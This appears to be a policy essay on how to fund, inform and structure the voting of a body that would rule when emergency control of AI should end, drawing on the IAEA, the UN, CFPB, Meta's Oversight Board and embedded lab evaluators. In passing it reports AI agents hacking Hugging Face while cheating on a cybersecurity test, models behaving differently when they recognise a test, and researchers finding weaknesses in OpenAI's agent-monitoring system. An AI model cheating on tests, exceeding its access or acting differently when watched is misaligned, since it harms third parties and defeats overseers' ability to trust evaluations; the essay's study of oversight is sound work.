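The IAEA planned to collect €378 million and $61 million from its members for 2026, according to its *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The United States pays the most, with a basic rate of 25%. Richer states pay more than their basic rate towards inspections because some poorer states still get a discount. Members must pay within thirty days of the IAEA's request or by the first day of the year, whichever is later.

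Many states pay much later than that. In May 2026 €124.2 million was outstanding, nearly a third of the previous year's total, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). By June the Agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half its members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

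APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, by two former officials, blames the shortfall on the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the budget, and calls their delays "bullying behaviour". The only penalty is that a state more than two years behind loses its vote. Under the same rule, if the ruling body decided once a year, a holder of emergency control could withhold its payments through two rulings before facing any penalty. An agency can also run short of money when its largest payer likes its work. The United States supported the inspectors' findings on Iran, so it was probably not punishing them for those findings.

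The UN had a worse shortage, as the United States is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget but paid nothing in 2025, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026). The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" in January 2026. At the time, Venezuela owed $38 million and had lost its vote in the General Assembly, while the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion and could still vote. This is because the loss of a vote depends on how many years' dues a state has missed, not on the amount it owes.

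On 30 April the United States accounted for 73% of unpaid dues to the UN's regular budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). By then the UN was abolishing about 2,900 posts. Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that the United States paid $725 million in September but still owed more than $4 billion, including peacekeeping dues. The American government says it owes considerably less.

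A government can win concessions from an international organisation by withholding money. In the late 1990s Congress made payment of American arrears to the UN conditional on reforms and obtained a lower American share of the budget, among other things. The Congressional Research Service notes that in April 2026 the administration reportedly offered to pay a significant part of what it owed if the UN changed its pension system and cut senior posts. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that dues are an obligation but that he did not find the American withholding "illogical", according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. He has a point, since governments should be able to question how an organisation spends their taxpayers' money. But a government can also make its payment depend on getting the ruling it wants about AI.

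States can also cut the body's funding before it is due. A researcher quoted in GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome* found cases of China and Russia blocking or reducing funds for UN investigations of human rights abuses. If governments voted each year on the ruling body's budget, they could approve its salaries but refuse to pay for its model tests. The founders should fix the whole budget for several years, with automatic increases for inflation.

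A reserve helps only if it is large. In November 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was short of a quarter of its €83 million budget, according to Deutsch (2026), *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million share by October, according to an outside expert cited in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The organisation had already used up a reserve of €8 million, enough for about five weeks of its full budget, and planned to pause operations in December. If the coalition in the invented case owed half the ruling body's budget and paid nothing for two years, the body would need a full year's budget in reserve.

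The body must also be allowed to build that reserve. Guterres asked the General Assembly to change a rule that required the UN to credit unspent money back to its members, even money that some of them had never paid. The Assembly revised its financial rules in June 2026 to ease the shortage.

A low cap on each state's share of the budget would make the body less dependent on any one state, but it would not help if fifteen governments that all profit from the same project paid late together. A penalty that affected something the coalition wanted would be more effective. For example, if the coalition's payment was more than ninety days late, the project could lose its exemption from the ban until the money arrived.

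### Gifts

Voluntary gifts are quicker to arrange than dues because nobody has to agree on how much each member owes. The UN's scientific panel on AI has four named donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel has not published the amounts, any conditions, or how much of the support is in cash. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the panel could keep operating if it lost a donor. Tucker and colleagues recommend putting all contributions into a common pool, so that no government pays for a particular piece of work.

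Pooling gifts would hide whose money paid for what, but the panel would still know who might stop giving. Gifts can also fall quickly. The United States gave the UN system $14.27 billion in 2024, counting dues and gifts, and was by far its largest contributor. In December 2025 it pledged $2 billion for humanitarian aid, a fraction of what it had given before.

A gift may also be useless if the basic budget fails. The pause at the chemical weapons organisation was to include work in Syria that donors had partly paid for. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website sensibly limits voluntary contributions to safety research, training and similar activities. A ruling body should go further and refuse all gifts, because a donation from the project or from a company under the ban would look like a bribe even without conditions.

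### Income of its own

Central banks rarely have to ask for money because they earn interest on the bonds they hold. They pay their own costs from this income and normally hand the rest to the government. In 2023, however, the Federal Reserve lost about $114 billion because it paid more interest to banks than it earned on its bonds. It carried on because it can create the dollars it spends. Sweden's central bank lost so much that it had to ask parliament for almost 44 billion kronor in 2024, and received 25 billion. A ruling body could not create money, so a bad year would be a much greater risk to it than to either bank.

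The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises banks and lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve. By law its director may request whatever the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap. This was originally 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, which came to about $785 million for 2024. Payday lenders argued that the arrangement was unconstitutional because Congress did not vote on the money each year. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two, holding that it was enough for Congress to have passed a law identifying the money's source and purpose.

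The victory did not protect the bureau for long. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, also President Trump's budget chief, requested no money for the next quarter, saying the bureau had enough in reserve. That summer Congress lowered the bureau's funding cap from 12% to 6.5%. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could pay the bureau only out of profits, and that the Fed had none because of its losses. A federal judge disagreed at the end of December, and Vought requested money again in January 2026. The bureau's legal right to the money gave it little protection while the president could choose a director who did not want it. A body that rules on when emergency control of AI should end should therefore receive its money on a fixed date, without anyone having to request it.

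The body could also be funded by fees or taxes, but most of those connected with AI would give it a stake in its own ruling. If it received a share of the licence fees that companies paid under the controls, it would lose that income when it ended the controls. A levy on AI chips would probably raise more after the controls ended, because companies would buy more chips, so it would reward the body for ending them wrongly. A tax on something unrelated to AI would be better. France, for example, has taxed air tickets since 2006 to help pay for medicines in poor countries. But governments would still collect such a tax and could keep the money.

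### A trust paid in advance

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and expected this to last about six years. It added $150 million in 2022. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta cannot take the money back when the board overturns its decisions, as the board often has.

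But a trust that spends its capital eventually needs more, and a founder who dislikes the rulings can wait until the money runs out. Secure funding also doesn't widen a body's authority. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its advice on general policy. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first asking the board's opinion.

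An endowment avoids the need for top-ups by paying for the body out of investment returns. Suppose the ruling body has 200 staff, at an assumed cost of $250,000 each per year. That comes to $50 million a year, roughly a tenth of the IAEA's budget. If the trustees withdraw 4% of the fund each year, they need

$50 million ÷ 0.04 = $1.25 billion.

This is less than the United States owed to the UN's regular budget in April 2026. The fund would keep its value only if its investments earned 4% a year above inflation, which is optimistic for safe bonds. If they earned 3%, the fund would need $1.67 billion.

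The body also needs secure computers to test models itself, and these could easily cost more than the staff. Suppose one AI chip costs $5 an hour, including power, technicians and a guarded building. Running it for a year costs $43,800, so each chip increases the endowment needed by about $1.1 million.

| AI chips in use all year | Computing per year | Total per year | Endowment at 4% | Endowment at 3% |
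|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $50 million | $1.25 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 100 | $4.4 million | $54 million | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 1,000 | $44 million | $94 million | $2.3 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 10,000 | $438 million | $488 million | $12.2 billion | $16.3 billion |

The price per chip and the number of chips are both guesses. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training it, but a thorough search for hidden abilities may involve retraining the model many times. The body could save a lot of money by renting chips only before each annual ruling. Renting 10,000 chips for one month would cost about $37 million, which is less than the cost of renting 1,000 chips for a year. If training were banned, many companies would have idle chips, although the body would have to secure them first.

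The trustees would need to avoid ordinary share funds, which hold large stakes in chip makers and AI developers. Those companies' share prices would probably jump if the ban ended, so the body's income would depend on its ruling. Government bonds from many countries would be safer if they were kept in several places outside the coalition, so that no single government could freeze them all. This would not protect the members' private finances. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court, and some lost the use of their bank cards.

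Governments may be unwilling to set aside a billion dollars or more for an emergency that might never come. A cheaper option is to make the holder pay at the start. Under the founding agreement, the project's exemption from the ban could begin only when the coalition has deposited enough to run the ruling body for ten years. If the deposit earned 4% a year, about $406 million would cover the staff, and about $760 million would cover both the staff and 1,000 chips. A coalition in a hurry to start would have a strong reason to pay. If the ban was still in force after ten years, the coalition would have to make a new deposit or lose the exemption.

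## Access to secret technical information

The members can judge only the evidence they receive, however well the founders pay and protect them. In the invented case, the directors handed over a summary of their tests, and half the body accepted it. If the holder of emergency control can choose what the members read, it has little need to bribe or dismiss them to influence their ruling.

A ruling on whether the ban must end would depend on at least five kinds of evidence, and the project or its governments hold nearly all of it.

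| Evidence | What it could show | Who holds it | Why they might withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | What the models can do, and whether safeguards stop them | The project | Results could guide an attacker, or weaken the case for the ban |
| Training records | How a model gained its abilities, and whether its developers trained it to pass the tests | The project | Competitors could copy the methods |
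| Incident reports | How often systems misbehave in use | The project, victims, police | Embarrassment and lawsuits |
| Security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Whether a thief could copy the model | The project's security staff, intelligence agencies | A list of weaknesses helps thieves |
| Intelligence on rival projects | Whether anyone else could soon repeat the disaster | The coalition's intelligence agencies | It exposes their sources |

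Most of this secrecy has honest reasons, so outsiders cannot easily spot secrecy that is dishonest. The directors might withhold a test because it describes a working attack on power stations or because its results were reassuring, and they would give the same explanation in either case.

The project's directors could also mislead the members with genuine documents. Suppose the project attacks its new defences 200 times and breaks through ten times. If the directors hand over only the ten reports of those failures, the members learn how the defences failed, but not that they held against 95% of the attacks. To notice that reports were missing, the members would need a list of every test, which the project's staff would have to write when they ran the tests.

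A project that rarely tests its models has little to disclose. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that companies' own policies varied a lot in 2025. OpenAI's called for testing at every doubling of computing power, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore require six rounds of tests under OpenAI's policy, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's. Founders should set the schedule themselves, and the ruling body should get each report on the same day as the project's leaders.

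The holder may not be the first to know about an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A ruling body should therefore take reports directly from victims and the police.

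Even a full set of test results is limited evidence, because models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and may behave differently as a result. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the test setting. Members could not take good behaviour in a test as proof that the danger has passed, or an alarming result from a contrived test as proof that it persists, so they would also need records of how the models behave in ordinary use.

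### Inspecting without seeing everything

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict for decades. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives its inspectors wider rights. Under it, a government can ask for *managed access*, which lets it limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb. The limits must not stop inspectors from checking that a site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

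The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules for short-notice inspections. To protect secrets, the host may, for example, remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings to enter. If it keeps inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question in another way.

An AI project could do much the same. To find out whether a model can take over the computers of a simulated power station, the members' staff could bring a test to the project's site, run it there on a sealed computer, and take away only the success rate. The members would not need a copy of the model.

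But both sides would have to trust the equipment. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed devices to measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light. The host may fear that the device records more than it shows, and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged the light. The three parties never put the system into regular use. The directors of an AI project could secretly swap in a different model for testing.

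Inspectors may also arrive too late. The IAEA asked for years to see a building at Parchin, an Iranian military base. In September 2015 Iranian staff took dust samples there while the IAEA monitored them. The samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove anything. The IAEA reported that Iran's work at the site since early 2012 had seriously undermined inspectors' ability to check what had happened there.

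Someone can alter a model in minutes, so the project could send the ruling body a *hash* of each model as soon as training ends. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but it would let the members' staff check that the model they are testing has not changed since training ended.

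Intelligence on rivals is harder to verify, because governments choose what to share and have their own reasons for sharing it. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office about ten years before its date. The Agency concluded that the documents were forgeries, and its director general reported this to the Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

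The ruling body may face the same difficulty if the coalition's spies report that a rival country is secretly building a copy of the escaped system. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues relies partly on state intelligence to find hidden AI chips, but also on electricity use, supply records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues admit that these checks could leak sensitive information, but think they are worth the risk. An outsider can check power bills and chip sales more easily than a spy's report. The body's members should also ask countries outside the coalition for intelligence, since those countries would be keen to expose a mistake.

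### A legal right to secret files

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, founded in 2019, has about as strong a right to secret material as any watchdog. It can see anything a federal department holds, including classified files and legal advice, except confidential cabinet papers. A separate committee of Canadian parliamentarians has a weaker right, because ministers can refuse it some secrets.

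The right of access has not always worked smoothly. In its early annual reports, the review agency complained about delays and having to rely on the staff of Canada's electronic spying agency to search that agency's records. In 2023 the government relaxed the cabinet exception for a review of foreign interference, but only for papers it had already shown to another investigator. The review agency's members objected and asked for every relevant paper. They were right to do so, because someone else had chosen the papers they were offered.

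The government is probably more willing to share so much secret information with the review agency because the agency can only make recommendations. A body with the power to end emergency control should expect more resistance when it asks for such information.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also has a legal right to classified records on counterterrorism programmes. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats. One seat was already vacant, so only one member, a Republican, remained. Without a quorum the board could not open new investigations or publish reports in its own name. Two of the three Democrats, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge, Reggie Walton, ruled their removal unlawful. An appeals court suspended his order in July. The Supreme Court's decision against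 Rebecca Slaughter a year later left them little hope of returning.

The statute still gave the board a right to the records, but there was no board to use it. A ruling body's technical staff should therefore keep their access if the body loses its quorum, and continue collecting evidence for replacements from the reserve list.

### A secret inventory in Northern Ireland

A ruling body will sometimes have to announce a finding whose basis it cannot publish. In 1997 the British and Irish governments set up a commission, led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain, to oversee the disarmament of Northern Ireland's armed groups. On 26 September 2005 he announced that the IRA had put all its weapons beyond use.

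The commissioners had watched this happen and counted the weapons. But the IRA had insisted on secrecy, so the commissioners published no inventory or photographs. To support his account, De Chastelain instead pointed out that the quantities were consistent with estimates from the British and Irish security forces, and that two clergymen had also watched. Alec Reid was a Catholic priest, and Harold Good was a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland.

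The British and Irish governments welcomed the announcement. Ian Paisley, who led the largest unionist party, called it a cover-up and said the clergymen were not independent because the IRA had accepted them. In early 2006 a separate monitoring body said it had received reports that the IRA had kept some weapons. De Chastelain's commission consulted the security forces again and stood by its finding. Paisley's party did not agree to share power with Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally, until March 2007, after Sinn Féin had accepted the police and the IRA had kept the peace for another eighteen months.

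The certificate alone therefore persuaded mainly people who already wanted to accept it. The clergymen helped, but the sceptics had not chosen them. In the invented case, the companies under the ban and the countries outside the coalition could each choose a witness, subject to a security check. The witnesses would see everything the members saw and say publicly whether the members had received what they asked for. If the body ruled that the ban should continue, a statement from the companies' own witness that the evidence was real would carry more weight than anything the directors could say.

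### Britain's early access to new models

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. It depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI's 2025 *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* described the company's arrangements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary agreements.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure. According to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release,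 Reversing Trump Policy* adds that Anthropic had not given the institute the latest version of its powerful Mythos model or explained why.

It is reasonable to want to check a model's security before sending it abroad, but a foreign government could interrupt the institute's work with a request to two companies, and Britain had to lobby to get the access back. When a journalist asked whether the restored access would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A ruling body could not work on these terms, because whoever held the model could cut off access just before a ruling. The founders should make access a condition of the project's exemption from the ban, so that the project could not lawfully train a model that it refused to show the body.

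### Evaluators inside the AI companies

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. They spent two days at OpenAI's offices, then four more over two further visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged in their report that they had too much material to analyse unaided.

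Ryan Greenblatt and two others gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A ruling body would probably have to use AI too, and under a ban the best models would belong to the project. If the body's members used those models to search the project's files, they would be relying on the project to check itself. Weaker models from several other developers would be safer for this work, with people checking a sample of the results.

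In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

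Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Anthropic would also pay Accenture for the work. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

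On 15 October Anthropic announced a much better arrangement with METR, in which six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish their findings without approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier still need permission to publish.

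OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team as large as METR's team at Anthropic, but on much stricter terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Broadly that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
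| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves the staff; if others make contact, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Confidential information, including evidence behind a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of OpenAI's four evaluators can read its internal chat system. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

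The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This restriction prevents evaluators from publishing rumors, but a ruling body should be able to hear employees under oath and decide for itself whether to believe them.

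Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. For a government project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for dissent in which a representative argues the employee's case so the employee can stay anonymous. A ruling body could run such a channel so that the project would not learn who had used it.

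Good access changes what outsiders conclude. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February, on AI systems that automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. A company that sells AI has a motive to make the risk look small, and evaluators like METR look mainly for dangers it might have missed. The holder of emergency control has the opposite motive, so a ruling body would also have to look for dangers the holder had exaggerated.

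### Rules for the ruling body's own access

The body should employ its own engineers, although every additional person who reads the project's secrets could leak them or attract hackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But if the project employs 2,000 people, twenty inspectors add 1% to the number who know its secrets. They can work at the project's site, on its machines, and take nothing away without a check. Outsiders also find weaknesses that insiders miss. In October, METR reported that two researchers spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

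Reuters mentions a proposal to have company employees watch the embedded evaluators at work. The project's guards could reasonably search the inspectors' bags and files as they leave, but should not sit beside them while they work, because the directors would then know which questions to prepare for.

Those engineers should run the decisive tests themselves and be free to repeat any test that the directors cite. The project could make a model look more dangerous than it is by switching off its safeguards, coaching it towards an attack, or leaving a known weakness unrepaired. Repeating the test under normal conditions would expose this. The directors might object that testing a dangerous model could cause an accident, especially if the testers do not know it well. The project's safety staff could therefore have the right to halt a test, as long as they report each halt and its reason to the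 members the same day. The members would then notice if the staff halted every test that might be reassuring.

The holder of emergency control must also not be able to revoke the members' security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that decisions about who receives a clearance belong to the executive branch, and courts have since been reluctant to review them. An American holder could therefore leave a member in office but stop her from reading anything classified. Federal judges and members of Congress need no clearance because their office entitles them to see secrets, and the ruling body's founders could give its members the same status. A member with this access might be a spy or become one. To reduce that risk, investigators can examine candidates before appointment, and the outside tribunal that rules on dismissals could suspend a member's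 access within a day on strong evidence. The next person on the reserve list would then see the same files in her place.

Every ruling needs a published summary that gives the number of votes on each side, the reasons in general terms, and a list of what the members asked for and did not get. If the summary revealed that the defences fail against one kind of attack, people would try that attack. The members could instead state how likely they think another disaster is without naming the weakness, and keep a full sealed record to be published after, say, ten years. METR's terms at Anthropic show that evaluators can describe a redaction without revealing what was removed.

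Finally, if the directors withhold evidence, the members should presume that it would have weakened the case for the ban. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the reasoning in 1981. Suppose the project's tests put the yearly chance of another disaster at 1%, 2%, 3% or 4%. The directors know which, and want the members to think it is high. If the figure is 4%, they will show it. If they show nothing, the members can therefore infer that it is 3% at most, so directors with a figure of 3% will show it too. The same reasoning then applies to 2%. Only directors with a figure of 1% gain nothing by showing it, so members who are shown nothing should assume 1%.

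The argument requires the members to know that the evidence exists, which is why they need the list of tests and the hashes. It also requires the directors to have no other reason to withhold the evidence, and the security objection is strongest on this point. The most alarming result might be a working method for shutting down hospitals. If the directors withheld it to keep the method secret and the members assumed 1%, the body could end the ban when the danger was greatest.

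Managed access removes most of this excuse, because two vetted engineers can read the result in a locked room at the project's site. Refusing to let them in is then much more suspicious. If the directors still refuse, the presumption should first end the project's exemption, as a deadlock would, and leave the ban in place until the members have seen the evidence. If the directors object that the result is too dangerous for even two vetted engineers to read, that danger is also a reason to stop the project's own training.

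## Voting rules and combining several bodies

Members who have seen all the evidence can still disagree, and the voting rule then determines the result. Requiring more votes to end emergency control makes a wrongful ending less likely but a wrongful continuation more likely. A simple model shows roughly how large these effects are.

Suppose the ruling body has nine members, and each correctly judges whether the danger has passed 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least k of n members are right is

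P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where p is 0.7 and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. There are 36 ways to choose seven members out of nine, so exactly seven are right with probability 36 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3², or 26.7%. Adding the figures for five, six, seven, eight and nine members gives 90.1%. A majority is therefore wrong 9.9% of the time, whether the danger has passed or not.

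If a nine-member body needs seven votes to end the controls, it wrongly ends them only 0.4% of the time while the danger persists. But once the danger has passed, it wrongly continues them 53.7% of the time. If the holder controls two members who always vote to continue, the other seven must all vote to end the controls. Each votes correctly 70% of the time, so all seven do so only 8.2% of the time (0.7⁷), and wrongful continuation rises to 91.8%.

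The founders could reverse the default, so that the controls lapse unless seven members vote to continue them. The holder's two members would then help the holder much less, because it would still need votes from five of the other seven.

| Votes required | Members the holder controls | Wrongful ending | Wrongful continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to end | 0 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 to end | 0 | 2.5% | 27.0% |
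| 7 to end | 0 | 0.4% | 53.7% |
| 5 to end | 2 | 2.9% | 35.3% |
| 7 to end | 2 | 0.02% | 91.8% |
| 7 to continue | 0 | 53.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 to continue | 2 | 35.3% | 2.9% |

The reversed rule has the opposite weakness, because a supermajority rule is most dangerous when those who benefit from the default control some of the votes. If companies under the ban controlled two members who always voted to end it, all seven of the others would have to vote to continue it, and the body would lift controls on a real danger 91.8% of the time.

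### How many votes to require

The right voting threshold depends on how the harm of wrongly ending emergency control compares with the harm of wrongly continuing it. *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann's review of the mathematics of group decisions, reports that a simple majority is the best rule if the members are equally competent and the options are symmetric. The options are not symmetric if wrongly ending control could kill thousands of people.

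Suppose that before the vote the danger is equally likely to have passed or to persist, and that each of nine members independently judges correctly 70% of the time. If seven members vote to end the controls and two to continue them, the danger is (0.7/0.3)⁷⁻², or about 69, times as likely to have passed as to persist. After a vote of six to three, it is only about 13 times as likely. Founders who think a wrongful ending is between 13 and 69 times as bad as a wrongful continuation should therefore require seven votes to end the controls.

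Even a unanimous vote by the nine judges multiplies the odds that the danger has passed by only about 2,050. Someone who expects a wrongful ending to cause human extinction, and counts that as 10,000 times worse than a wrongful continuation, should never let these judges end the ban. No threshold is higher than unanimity, so that person would need better judges or more of them.

Annual rulings make a supermajority more attractive than it appears in the table, because the body can correct a wrongful continuation the next year but often can't undo a wrongful ending. If the members judged afresh each year, a majority rule would wrongly end the controls within five rulings 41% of the time, compared with 2% for a rule that required seven votes to end them. After the danger had passed, the seven-vote rule would keep the controls in place through three further rulings only 16% of the time, but 77%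 of the time if the holder controlled two members. In practice, the same members would look at much of the same evidence each year and often repeat their mistakes, so the risk of a wrongful ending would grow more slowly than these figures imply, and wrongful continuations would take longer to correct.

Hastings-Woodhouse also sets the voting threshold according to whether a decision can be reversed. The board of her national AI project could change its reporting requirements by a simple majority, but would need a supermajority to resume training after a pause. Like her demand for safety cases, the supermajority rule restrains the project, but it would protect the project's monopoly if it also applied to the companies under the ban.

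### Members who make the same mistakes

The French philosopher Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and a huge group is almost certain to. In the model, a majority vote of 99 members would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases, compared with about one case in ten for nine members. This seems to be a strong argument for large bodies.

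The weak point is the assumption that voters err independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that anything that influences several voters at once can make them err together, even if they never speak to each other. In one of their examples, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Adding jurors doesn't help, because they all see the same misleading film. Members of a ruling body could also err together, because they would read the same test results and many would have studied in the same departments.

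Suppose the shared evidence is sound in five cases out of six, and each member judges those cases correctly 80% of the time. In the other cases the evidence is misleading, and each member is right only 20% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall, as before.

| | Independent members | Members with shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 9: either error | 9.9% | 18.0% |
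| Majority of 99: either error | under 0.01% | 16.7% |
| 7 of 9 to end: wrongful ending | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 7 of 9 to end: wrongful continuation | 53.7% | 38.5% |

Ninety extra members now reduce the error by only about one percentage point, because a majority can't do better than the evidence, which is misleading one time in six. The third row is more worrying. A wrongful ending is almost thirty times as likely as under the independent model, even though a supermajority is supposed to prevent this error. If seven members reach the same conclusion from one misleading report, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

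A respected colleague can have a similar effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a 1989 result about groups in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability. A huge group is still almost certain to be right if this probability is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each voter's chance of being right. When p is 0.7, the limit is 29%. Above the limit, the majority will usually be wrong whenever the leader is. The project's chief scientist could easily have that much influence over members who aren't specialists in AI.

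The founders can reduce these shared errors by choosing members from different fields and giving them different sources. Two teams of engineers could test the model separately, and some members could start from incident reports rather than from the project's own tests. Each member could submit a sealed estimate before the group meets. Members should still discuss the evidence afterwards, because discussion can make them better informed. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this benefit outweighs the old worry that discussion destroys independence.

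In theory, the founders could also give more votes to members who are right more often. The best weight for a member who is right with probability p is proportional to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so someone who is right 90% of the time should have about 2.6 times as many votes as someone who is right 70% of the time. But nobody could measure how often each member is right on such a rare question. The weighted votes in Forethought's draft depend on shares in the project, which don't measure accuracy.

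### Ackerman's rising majorities

The voting threshold can rise as an emergency continues. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator", under which each renewal of emergency powers would need a larger majority in the legislature. The government could act alone for at most a week if the legislature was in session, or two weeks if it was not. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

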